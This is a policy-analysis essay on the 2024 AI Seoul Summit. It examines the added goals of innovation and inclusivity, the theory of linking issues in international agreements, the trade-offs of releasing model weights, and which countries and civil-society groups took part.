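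Officials also made arguments about international politics. At the AI Global Forum, Cho, the foreign minister, said that differing national rules make compliance harder for companies and leave people unsure of their rights, and he hoped participants would agree on common priorities. According to the Asia Business Daily, the presidential office argued that the wider agenda had made the summits the only forum in which leaders discussed AI governance comprehensively. That claim depends on what counts as comprehensive, since G7 leaders had welcomed a whole policy framework for AI the previous December.

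They spoke just as openly about national advantage. Park expected leadership in setting AI norms to help South Korea become an "AI G3 country", meaning one of the world's top three. Wang saw the hosting role as recognition of Yoon's initiatives and of South Korean companies' technical strength. Eom noted that the Ministerial Statement included South Korea's vision for energy-efficient AI and semiconductors. Lee had already promoted such chips at Bletchley. Cho had described his country as a leading producer of AI hardware, so the aim was commercial as well as environmental.

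These interests don't show that the stated reasons were insincere. Yoon had talked about unequal access in 2022, before there was an AI summit to host. The case for innovation is harder to separate from national interest. Innovation entered his list of principles a year later, together with a call to remove regulations, and his officials wanted light rules for their country's industry.

### What the UK gained

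The UK could easily accept the new goals because its ministers already described their policy in similar terms. In her foreword to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (6 February 2024), Donelan called her approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The government expected every country to need AI laws eventually, but it planned to wait until it understood the risks better. In international work, it wanted safety to underpin other cooperation on AI without "supplanting" it. It was also spending £38 million, at first mainly in Africa, on "safe, responsible and inclusive AI innovation". That phrase, published three months before the summit, contains all three Seoul goals.

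The UK also got its second summit quickly. In the February paper, the government presented South Korea's agreement to co-host as a way to maintain the momentum of Bletchley. The UK may have let South Korea add its own themes in exchange for a quick follow-up, but none of the documents describes such a bargain.

The UK was also able to keep safety as a heading. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* sets out three priorities for the meeting. Under safety, countries were to reaffirm their commitment and "further develop a roadmap". Under innovation they were to "emphasise the importance" of promoting it, and under inclusivity they were to "champion" the fair sharing of AI's benefits. Officials can write a roadmap and others can check it, whereas under the other two priorities countries only had to voice support. The same page describes AI safety and the potential capabilities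 of the most advanced models as the focus of the discussions.

Yoon and Sunak explained the three goals together on 20 May, in an article for Britain's i newspaper and the South Korean daily JoongAng Ilbo. The Japan Times (2024) gave its English title as "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*, they wrote that governments could promote innovation by investing in computing infrastructure and research and by not regulating start-ups too heavily. On safety, they planned to urge companies to assess and respond to AI's risks. On inclusivity, they wanted to work with other partners so that AI would help with poverty and climate change.

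The reported passages do not specify how far the restraint towards start-ups should go. This matters because some developers of frontier AI are young companies. xAI and Mistral AI, for example, were little more than a year old when they accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The order of the goals also varied. Yoon and Sunak wrote of "innovation, safety and inclusivity", and Cho used the same order at the forum, whereas the British list of priorities and the declaration begin with safety. This is weak evidence of a difference between the hosts, since Yoon also began with safety in his opening remarks. The British account of the results is stronger evidence. Saqib Bhatti, a junior UK technology minister, told the House of Commons on 23 May that innovation and inclusivity had been "at the core of the summit's agenda", but he gave them one paragraph near the end of a statement that was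 otherwise almost entirely about safety.

### Motives that observers inferred

Some explanations go beyond what either government said. Just after Bletchley, Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that British influence over AI might already have peaked, and that the UK should now try to keep a useful "seat at the table". He added that a country that had left the EU would like to offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules. A broader summit with an Asian partner would suit both aims. But Gill was writing about the first summit, months before the new goals appeared, so his article is evidence of Britain's general situation, not of its reasons in 2024.

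Foreign Brief's *South Korea-UK led AI summit to conclude* linked the two hosts' "pro-innovation outlooks" to a wish to catch up with the United States and China. For South Korea, this is close to what Park said in public. It fits the UK less well, because the February paper's economic argument depended on safety. The paper quotes Sunak's view that a reputation as "a global leader in safe AI" would attract jobs and investment. If the British government believed this, it had a commercial reason to keep safety prominent. Some critics suspect that AI companies lobbied for the wider agenda, but the two governments' statements neither confirm this nor rule it out.

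### Language the drafters could borrow

Innovation and inclusion were new as goals (Korea Times, 2024), but diplomats had been using the words for some time. Both ideas appear in the opening paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK Government. The February paper describes the Global Partnership on AI's work as grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. It also records that G20 leaders endorsed an approach to governance that balances AI's benefits and risks in New Delhi in September 2023.

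In his opening remarks, Yoon mentioned the UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which had produced general principles and a code of conduct. He presented both as attempts to set global digital norms, and the Seoul summit as a way to bring them together. A day later, the ministers used almost the same words as the UN when they wrote of promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy AI and sustainable AI development" in the Ministerial Statement, as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024).

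Governments were still negotiating the wording of the Seoul Declaration on 20 May, a day before their leaders adopted it, according to Park. Familiar phrases help when time is short, because a government that has approved a phrase in one forum has little reason to oppose it in another. Seven of the ten countries belonged to the G7 and had already accepted the Hiroshima texts. This also makes motives harder to judge, since a delegation could have accepted "inclusivity" out of conviction or simply because its government had already signed texts that used the word.

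## Do the three goals support one another or compete?

The leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated without explaining how. Interrelated goals could help one another or compete for the same money and officials. A government deciding whether to hold back a product for testing, or how many countries to invite to a negotiation, needs to know which is true. There is a good argument that each goal helps the others, but it holds only under certain conditions.

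### How each goal could help the others

Safety can help innovation by earning trust. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records cannot easily check how often the model invents a diagnosis. If an independent body has tested the model and published the results, the hospital has a better reason to buy it. A serious accident reduces trust and hurts careful companies too, as happened in the nuclear industry after Chernobyl.

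The link between safety and adoption is strongest for ordinary failures and weakest for the risks that most worried the governments at Bletchley. The hospital will probably notice if the model gets dosages wrong. It is unlikely to notice that the same model could help someone make a pathogen, since that ability doesn't make the summaries worse. Customers therefore reward reliability more than they reward tests for frontier risk. A company that delays a release for such tests also bears the cost of the delay alone, while its competitors benefit from the public's trust in AI.

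Inclusion can help safety by making rules more acceptable to the people who must follow them. AI models cross borders easily, and a rule written by ten countries does not bind a developer in an eleventh. A government that helped write a rule is more likely to enforce it, and its officials can point out during drafting which parts they could not carry out, such as tests that need a laboratory their country lacks. Wider participation can also reveal dangers that a small group would miss. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers hardly tested.

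However, inviting more governments does little to make a rule more acceptable if they have no influence over the result. A rule may also be widely acceptable only because it requires very little.

Innovation can supply the tools for safety work. Researchers develop methods for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, engineers use one model to write thousands of test questions for another, and cheaper computing lets a public institute run tests it could not otherwise afford. But the same advances produce more capable models, which need more testing. Innovation makes AI safer only if the tools improve faster than the dangers grow. A general policy of encouraging innovation does not ensure this, and funding safety research specifically is more likely to achieve it.

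The goals also conflict in fairly ordinary ways. Safety testing delays a company's sales. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons contains dangerous information, so the institutes that hold it have to keep it from most of the world, including most governments. Innovation and inclusivity can conflict even when safety is not at issue, because developers recover their costs by charging for access, and cheaper access for poorer users may reduce their revenue.

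### A hard case: releasing a model's weights

The conflict is sharpest when a developer considers releasing a powerful model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others, including Meta and Mistral AI, have let anyone download the weights of some models. A person with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

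Downloading a model has clear advantages for access and research. A university can run the model without paying for each question. A health ministry can use it without sending patient records abroad, and nobody can later take away its access. Local programmers can adapt the model to a language that the developer neglected. Researchers, including those who work on safety, can examine the inside of the model, which they cannot do by sending it questions.

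The developer gives up control in exchange. When a company hosts a model itself, it can watch for misuse, ban a user, correct a fault for everyone or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this reliably, because the copies are on other people's machines. Users can also train a downloaded model further to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, often at a small fraction of the original training cost.

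A simple calculation shows why this matters for timing. Suppose that a developer could delay the release for a few months of tests, and call the cost of the delay D, which includes the lost benefits to users. Let p be the chance that the model has a dangerous ability that people cannot already get elsewhere, q the chance that the tests would find it, and H the harm that a release would then cause. If the developer would keep the weights private after a bad result, the delay is worth its cost when

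p × q × H > D.

With illustrative values of 2 per cent for p and one half for q, the delay is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 100 times as large as the loss from waiting. The harm could easily be that large if the model might help to cause an epidemic. For a model no more capable than those already available for download, p is close to zero, so the delay achieves little.

Hosting a model can limit the harm from misuse, because the developer can withdraw the model after the first signs of it. This is an argument for offering a model as a hosted service first and releasing its weights later if nothing alarming turns up. But users with poor internet connections or confidential data then have to wait, and a country that builds its public services on a hosted model depends on a foreign company's decisions.

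The case also shows that a single goal can provide reasons both for and against release. Innovation and inclusivity mostly favour release, as does the part of safety research that needs access to the weights. But inclusivity is also a reason for caution, since a release exposes people everywhere to the risk, including those who will never use the model and whose governments had no say. The three goals are a useful list of things to consider here, but the developer and its regulator still have to judge p, q, H and D for themselves.

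### How governments can trade one goal for another

Governments want different things from AI governance, which can make agreement easier if they negotiate several issues together. Scholars of international relations call this issue linkage. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, distinguished two reasons for it. In most of the well-known cases of the time, a country that was powerful on one issue used that power to get its way on another. But linkage can also benefit everyone, because governments can trade concessions and so reach agreements that would fail if negotiated separately.

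In a hypothetical case, Country A is home to several frontier AI developers and wants other countries to adopt a testing rule. Country B has no such developers and few specialists, so the rule would burden B more than it would help. However, B would like help training its officials and engineers, which A would have to pay for.

| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule alone | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
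| Training aid alone | −2 | +3 | A refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +1 | Both accept |

Each proposal would produce a net gain overall, but each fails alone because one country would lose. The package succeeds because each country gets something it values in return. It also depends on A keeping its promise. If B adopts the rule and the aid never arrives, B is left with −2, so B has good reason to ask for a budget and a date.

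This is the best theoretical case for putting safety and inclusivity on one agenda, but the Seoul Declaration contains no such bargain. The leaders mentioned both safety research and digital divides but did not make help with one conditional on action on the other. They left any such bargain to later negotiators.

Historical evidence suggests that real exchanges can work. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European negotiations over military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Many earlier scholars had looked mainly at successful negotiations, so they could not tell whether linkage helped. Poast included failed negotiations, compared similar cases with and without an offer of trade concessions, and found that such offers substantially raised the chance of agreement. The mechanism is the same as in the illustration, but alliances are binding treaties between a few states, so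 the size of the effect may not carry over to AI summits.

### When linkage gets in the way

Adding an issue can also destroy a deal. Suppose A insists on a copyright rule worth +1 to A and −2 to B. The package is now worth +4 to A and −1 to B, so B leaves. The three measures would still produce a combined gain of 3, but A would have to drop the new rule or offer B more to keep B in the deal. Even without the new rule, a slow and expensive negotiation could have wiped out B's gain, which was only 1.

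A different problem arises when countries can benefit from an agreement without joining it. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) examines when governments would choose to link two negotiations. Its main example pairs environmental protection with cooperation on research. Cleaner air benefits every country, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it. The results of joint research can be reserved, at least partly, for the countries that take part. If a country can join the research agreement only by also joining the environmental one, more countries will protect the environment.

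In Carraro and Marchiori's model, fewer countries take part in the research under a linked agreement than under a separate one, because some refuse the environmental obligations and are therefore left out of the research too. Governments that must agree unanimously on the linkage will choose it only if they gain more from wider environmental protection than they lose from narrower research cooperation. The model leaves out the extra effort of negotiating two issues together, which would make linkage even less attractive.

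Frontier safety, like clean air, benefits even those who do nothing to provide it. If a few countries stop a dangerous model from spreading, every country is safer. Governments could reward the countries that help by giving them access to computing power, training or shared research. But a reward works only if governments can withhold it, and the inclusivity goal is to spread AI's benefits widely. A summit that used access as a reward would have to deny it to some of the countries that need it most.

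Two more papers show that the effect of linking issues depends on how they are related. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries connected by trade and cross-border pollution. In this model, requiring agreements to cover several issues can make cooperation easier, make it harder, or have no effect. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, one grand agreement helps cooperation when the issues are separable, because a strong incentive to keep one promise can make up for a weak incentive to keep another. When the issues are complements, meaning that each is worth more if the other is present, a grand agreement hinders cooperation.

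This second result is awkward for the Seoul framing. Suppose that cooperation on safety and cooperation on innovation are worth 1 each alone and 5 together, and that breaking either promise brings a quick gain of 3. An agency in charge of only one issue would gain 3 but lose 4 by breaking its promise, so it would keep the promise. A government in charge of both could break both promises, gain 6 and lose only 5. The paper suggests handing complementary issues to separate, independent agencies. If the three goals do strengthen one another, it may therefore be wiser to leave safety testing to specialised institutes than to tie every subject into one agreement. The Seoul texts are not legally binding, and governments would lose mainly reputation by breaking them, so the result applies only loosely.

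Agendas most often become crowded because time is limited. The leaders' meeting in Seoul lasted ninety minutes. Split equally among the eleven signatories and three goals, that would have given each signatory less than three minutes per goal, even with no time for company chiefs or the heads of international organisations. Officials settle most of a text beforehand, but their time is also limited, and an extra subject takes up some of it whether or not it helps anyone reach a bargain.

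### Few countries or many

Inclusivity also raises the question of how many governments should take part. A common view is that large agreements are shallow because the least willing member limits what the others can promise. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) gave this view a formal basis and argued that agreements that begin with a few committed states and admit others later tend to end up deeper than those that begin large.

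Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explained their reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same water. The states stand in a line from the one that wants the least pollution, state 1, to the one that wants the most, state 11. The members vote on a single limit for all of them, and under majority rule the member in the middle gets its way. If all eleven join, state 6 decides the limit. If only the first five join, state 3 does, and the limit is much stricter. (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom required a two-thirds majority, which does not change the main point.)

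Gilligan objected that many treaties do not set one limit for everyone. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set different limits for different countries. If two states have agreed to pollute very little, they have no reason to pollute more when a reluctant third state joins. The third state wants a generous limit for itself but still prefers that the others pollute little. It can promise a small reduction, and all three are better off.

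To test this, Gilligan modelled a negotiation in which one state proposes a separate limit for each state it invites, and every invited state must accept. In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without an agreement, and a fifth would emit 2.

| | All five states join | The fifth state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other keen states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
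| Reluctant fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

When the fifth state joins, the three keen states other than the proposer cut their pollution further because they get something in return. The proposer pollutes slightly more, but the four keen states together still emit less. Gilligan proved that, in general for this type of problem, adding a member never weakens the commitments of existing members other than the proposer.

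The proof assumes that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round of bargaining. Gilligan acknowledged this assumption as a limitation. In the example, the reluctant state would most prefer to stay outside the treaty and benefit from the others' restraint, but the assumption rules that out. Real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state.

Gilligan also accepted that the trade-off appears where members need one common policy, such as a single currency. Parts of AI governance fit that description. A joint declaration has one text, so a reluctant signatory can weaken the wording for everyone. Safety institutes need similar methods if they are to rely on each other's results. But the duties behind a declaration can vary between countries. A country with frontier developers could test models before release, and a country without them could report incidents and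 send a few specialists to help. The companies' commitments from Seoul already have some of this flexibility, since each company writes its own safety framework.

Model weights are a harder case than pollution. In Gilligan's model, every reduction in pollution helps a little, whatever the other states do. But if eleven countries forbid the release of a dangerous model and a twelfth allows it, people in all twelve can download it, so a weak promise from the twelfth does very little good. Wide membership therefore matters more for weights than for pollution, and letting each member have its own standard helps less.

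The evidence from actual treaties is mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 environmental treaties and divided depth into several features. They found that more specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Provisions for assistance raised participation substantially, as the training aid does in the illustration. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group of states makes its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ so much, but expect it to disappear in follow-up agreements. These findings support offering countries assistance to join more than keeping promises vague, although an AI summit with precise testing duties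 might still lose some members.

### Scope and the proposal for two tracks

The number of countries and the number of subjects are separate choices. Gilligan used the Montreal Protocol as an example of wide early membership, since its first members, 29 states and the European Community, accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. Velasco and colleagues attribute the treaty's success partly to its narrow subject. A summit could likewise invite most of the world to discuss only frontier risk.

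Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo before the Paris meeting to advise governments and companies on the future of the summits. One of the main contributors, Henry de Zoete, had been the British prime minister's AI adviser and a lead negotiator for the Seoul summit, and another worked at Google DeepMind. The group assumed that advanced AI, their term for roughly what the governments at Bletchley called frontier AI, should remain the central subject. The scopes they compared differ in what else the summits would cover.

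| Scope | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI only | Bletchley | Concentrated work on severe risks | May seem too negative and neglect opportunities |
| Advanced AI plus its opportunities | Seoul | Draws in more participants and keeps the focus on the most capable systems | None given |
| Advanced AI plus other AI topics | Paris | Can include more people and concerns | Unclear who should attend; may import disputes such as those over social media |

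Under the middle scope, a summit could discuss how advanced AI might speed up medical research, or how poorer countries could get access to it. The widest scope would also let it discuss misinformation in general, including kinds that have little to do with advanced AI. Although Velasco and colleagues gave no drawback for the middle scope, discussions of opportunities also take up officials' time and can lead to disputes over who should get access and who should pay.

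They proposed to solve this by dividing the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI. It would consist of the leading companies, possibly as observers, and countries that qualify by criteria such as AI capabilities, concentration of experts or regulation. Track 2 would deal with uses of advanced AI in the public interest and would be open to a wider group. The members of Track 1 would set their own agenda and choose future hosts, and each host would set the agenda for Track 2. Governments would focus their political declarations on Track 1.

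This would keep other topics from crowding out frontier risk and let a fairly small group negotiate in detail. Velasco and colleagues conceded that it might create artificial divisions within AI governance, but they thought the unusual challenges of advanced AI justified a separate track. They also acknowledged that tension can arise between core members and guests, and that a selective group is likely to seem less legitimate and draw complaints that a few rich countries are deciding for everyone. They replied, in part, that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly.

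That reply is not entirely convincing. Those institutions do not specialise in the most capable systems, and the memo gives this as the reason for having the summits. The provisional list for Track 1 has fifteen countries and the EU. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit.

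Separate tracks would also make the bargain between A and B harder to reach. A would discuss the testing rule in Track 1, where B has no seat, and B would ask for training aid in Track 2, where nobody is negotiating a rule that A wants. A host could still arrange an exchange between the tracks, since hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces. Gilligan's result suggests another design: all the countries negotiate about frontier risk together but accept different duties. That would take longer, and a reluctant government could delay it, but B could at least ask for something in return.

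The release of model weights would belong to both tracks, Track 1 because of the risk of misuse and Track 2 because it widens access. If Track 1 alone set a common rule, the countries with the most to gain from free downloads would have no vote on it.

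## Did the new framing bring more countries and voices in?

Supporters of the wider agenda expected it to make the summits more legitimate. Political scientists use that word in two main senses, which Fritz Scharpf distinguished in his book on the European Union, *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from who takes part and how they decide, and output legitimacy comes from solving the problem. A village might accept a new flood wall because the residents voted for it, or because it keeps the water out.

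Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn (2019), in *The legitimacy and legitimation of international organizations*, treated legitimacy as a belief. An organisation has it to the extent that its audiences think it uses its authority properly, which they may judge by its procedures or its performance. Tallberg and Zürn distinguished legitimacy from legitimation, the effort to create that belief. A host government that describes its summit as inclusive is attempting legitimation, and people elsewhere may or may not believe it.

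Evidence of input legitimacy would include who was invited, who came, who signed, and whether anyone outside the core group changed a text. Evidence of output legitimacy would be whether governments agreed on thresholds for severe risk, tested models, shared the results or trained the officials they had promised to train. Surveys of people in the countries that stayed outside would be more direct evidence of either, since legitimacy is a belief. Signatures and guest lists are weaker evidence, but anyone can check them.

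### The argument for a wider agenda

Supporters of the new framing argue that developing countries had little reason to join a forum about risks from systems they do not build. A government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot order a test of a model made in California or delay its release, so its minister has little say at a summit only about such models. The same minister may urgently need to find the computing power, electricity and trained people to use AI at home at all.

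*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, treats missing out on AI as a danger in itself. The expert group, which the UN formed in October 2023, warned of "missed uses", benefits that people never receive because they do not trust AI or because their country lacks the capacity to use it. It also warned that widening digital divides could leave the gains to a handful of states, companies and individuals. On this view, a summit on frontier risk would address the concerns of countries that have advanced AI and neglect those of other countries.

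Co-sponsorship of UN resolutions suggests that many governments care about help with building AI capacity. In March 2024, the United States introduced a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. A Chinese resolution on building AI capacity gained more than 140 co-sponsors in July, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The comparison is rough, because the American text also dealt with digital divides, but help with capacity was at least as popular a subject as safety.

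One weakness in this argument is that Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, when the agenda was mainly frontier risk. The chance to meet the major powers may have been enough to attract them. Countries that build no frontier models also have a direct interest in the risks, since an epidemic that began with the misuse of AI would probably do the most harm where hospitals are weakest. In the safety session at Seoul, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, asked for special support to help countries of the Global South build resilience to AI risks, according to remarks published by Concordia AI. A summit about frontier risk could also have offered this support.

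### Comparing the signatures

The leaders who made inclusivity a goal came from the G7 states, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, together with the EU. None represented a country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that the hosts had invited the leaders of those countries and the heads of international organisations such as the UN and the OECD. Kenya was absent from the Seoul Declaration because nobody had asked it to join. The same small group had backed the testing plan at Bletchley, so the new framing did not change the group's size.

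The Ministerial Statement is a fairer comparison for the Bletchley Declaration, since both came from a larger group that met at ministerial level. The table counts only countries, so it leaves out the EU, which joined all three texts.

| Region | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Seoul Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Latin America | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle East, including Türkiye | 4 | 4 | 0 |
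| Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Europe | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 27 | 10 |

Twenty-five countries appear on both of the longer lists. Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only in Seoul. The regional totals hardly changed, because Mexico replaced Brazil and New Zealand replaced China. But the three missing countries have about 1.6 billion people, and the two new ones have about 135 million. Ireland's absence matters least, since the EU signed.

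New Zealand was not quite a newcomer either. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes it, and it joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, according to a note the UK government added to the text. Mexico is therefore the only country that the Seoul summit clearly brought in.

The invitations explain most of this. Allen and Adamson, of CSIS, wrote that the Seoul summit followed the same invitation list as Bletchley. The UK Government programme for the ministers' session expected representatives of 30 countries, all of them taking part in the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Bletchley's 28 signatories plus Mexico and New Zealand make 30, and 27 of these signed in Seoul, all but Brazil, China and Ireland. The hosts therefore probably approached only those 30 countries. If so, the number of signatures cannot show whether the new goals appealed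 to other countries, because they had no chance to sign. The much larger summits in Paris and New Delhi are better places to look for such an effect.

The number of signatories also overstates how many governments took part. Eight signatories are missing from the UK Government's list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The list includes only one African government, Rwanda, and none from Latin America. It could be incomplete, but the Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* reported that 21 delegations attended the ministers' session, including those of the EU and the UN, which suggests that it is not. Several governments therefore probably signed without sending anyone to Seoul. Their officials may have negotiated the text beforehand, but they had less chance to influence the discussion. In its coverage of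 the summit, even the state-run China Daily mentioned doubts because fewer countries took part than at Bletchley (Yang, 2024, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*).

### China

The Bletchley organisers had already been ambivalent about China. China took part in the first day and signed the declaration, but Britain did not list it among the "like-minded" participants on the second day and declined to say why. But China's science ministry then announced that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, as The Japan Times (2023) reported.

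The Seoul hosts invited China to the ministers' session but not to the leaders'. Nam reported on the eve of the summit that Beijing had confirmed it would send an official. China joined the talks but did not sign the Ministerial Statement, according to Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024) and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Eom, of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, said that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements. The text published by the Australian government lists every signatory to the Ministerial Statement, and China is not among them, so Eom is mistaken about the ministerial one.

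Landi and MLex gave no reason for China's decision, Yang did not mention it, and Concordia AI's review of 2024 does not explain it. China seems unlikely to have objected to the subject in general, since it had accepted a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and co-sponsored the American resolution in March.

Other parts of the statement may have been harder for Beijing to accept. The ministers planned to cooperate through their AI safety institutes, and China had no national institute. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, notes that China was also outside the group that planned the network of institutes. The ministers described their work as carrying out the priorities of the previous day's leaders' session, to which China was not invited. But missing that session cannot fully explain why China did not sign, because India,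 Kenya and Saudi Arabia were not there either, and they signed.

China was also building other forums. In July 2024, it held a ministerial round table on AI with more than 30 countries and published its own "Shanghai Declaration". Concordia AI described Chinese diplomacy that year as centred on the UN and on help for developing countries. If a wider agenda attracts governments, it should have attracted China, whose own diplomacy emphasised capacity-building. But China signed the text about frontier risk and did not join the one that added inclusivity. One case does not prove much, particularly when the reason is unknown, but this one does not support the argument for broadening.

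China's absence reduced both kinds of legitimacy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Bletchley text as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed, and Seoul did not produce another. Tse argued that an international testing network has to cover the main centres of frontier development, or nobody will know when a model is becoming too dangerous. In China, he said, at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks, so a network without them would have a large gap.

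Tse and the Chinese Academy of Sciences still took part in the summit, and American and Chinese officials held separate talks on AI the same month. Eom reported that South Korea's presidential office hoped continued contact would help bring Chinese leaders to later summits.

### Seven states and 118 states

In September 2024, the UN advisory body published a count of how many countries had joined seven international AI initiatives. These were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, the Bletchley Declaration and a "Seoul Ministerial Declaration", which is evidently the Seoul summit's Ministerial Statement.

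Seven of the UN's 193 member states belonged to all seven initiatives, and 118 belonged to none. The slide presentation of the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* gives the regional figures, from which the percentages can be calculated.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
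| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion than the figure of seven. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no other country could have belonged to all seven initiatives, however open the other six were. According to the slides, the 118 countries include nine of the top 60 AI nations, so the group is not limited to countries with hardly any AI.

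Still, the count measures only endorsement, so Rwanda's signature counts as much as that of the United States, regardless of how much each influenced the text. The advisory body also left out the UN's own work, including UNESCO's recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. A country absent from all seven initiatives could still have helped adopt one of those resolutions.

The Seoul summit emphasised inclusivity, but the number of countries that had joined none of the sampled initiatives would be 118 with or without it. Every country that signed its Ministerial Statement had also signed at Bletchley, except Mexico and New Zealand, and both of those belonged to the OECD when it adopted its AI principles in 2019. By this measure, the Bletchley summit brought in more new countries, even though it focused on danger. They included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which do not belong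 to the OECD, the G7 or the G20 and make up half of the six African states that had joined any of the initiatives.

The advisory body's reasons for wanting more countries involved match the two kinds of legitimacy. It argued that fairness requires more voices in decisions about a technology that affects everyone. A United Nations press release warned more sharply that the effects of AI could fall on most people without their having any say. The body also argued that rules must cover the whole world to work, for example to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and to detect incidents that cross borders.

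The UN's advisory body recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue at the UN, open to all member states, instead of a bigger summit. One meeting could concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. Velasco and colleagues had proposed assigning similar subjects to different groups of members, whereas the UN plan would cover them at separate meetings that everyone could attend. World leaders approved a dialogue in principle that September. The UN had set up the advisory body, so its preference for a UN forum was predictable, but no other forum includes the 118 countries.

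### Researchers, companies and campaigners

Civil society organisations and trade unions also wanted a place at the summits. More than 100 of them signed an open letter that called Bletchley "a missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly. They objected that the organisers had left out workers and other people whom AI affects directly.

After Seoul, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that attended both summits, said that the problem had "not necessarily been remedied". He was speaking to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. The British lists of participants support him:

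| Type of participant | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| International organisations | 7 | 3 |

A fall was to be expected because the hosts had planned Seoul as a "mini summit". The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024) referred only to "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society. But the groups did not shrink equally. Academic and civil society bodies slightly outnumbered companies at Bletchley, while in Seoul there were twice as many companies as such bodies. The exact figures depend on how organisations are classified. Concordia AI counted itself among ten academic and civil society organisations in Seoul, possibly because it included Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which the British list places among the companies. Moving the institute would change the count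 only slightly, to 10 such organisations and 17 companies.

The range of organisations narrowed too. Six of the nine on the Seoul list had been at Bletchley, and the other three were two South Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the African Commission on Human and People's Rights were on the Bletchley list but not the Seoul one. All nine organisations at Seoul came from Britain, Canada, China, South Korea or the United States, and neither list names a trade union.

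Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, welcomed Seoul's wider agenda because it gave more room to known harms, such as those to work, rights and public services. But the summit had not invited the people affected, and he wanted them to take part, including workers "on the sharp end of it".

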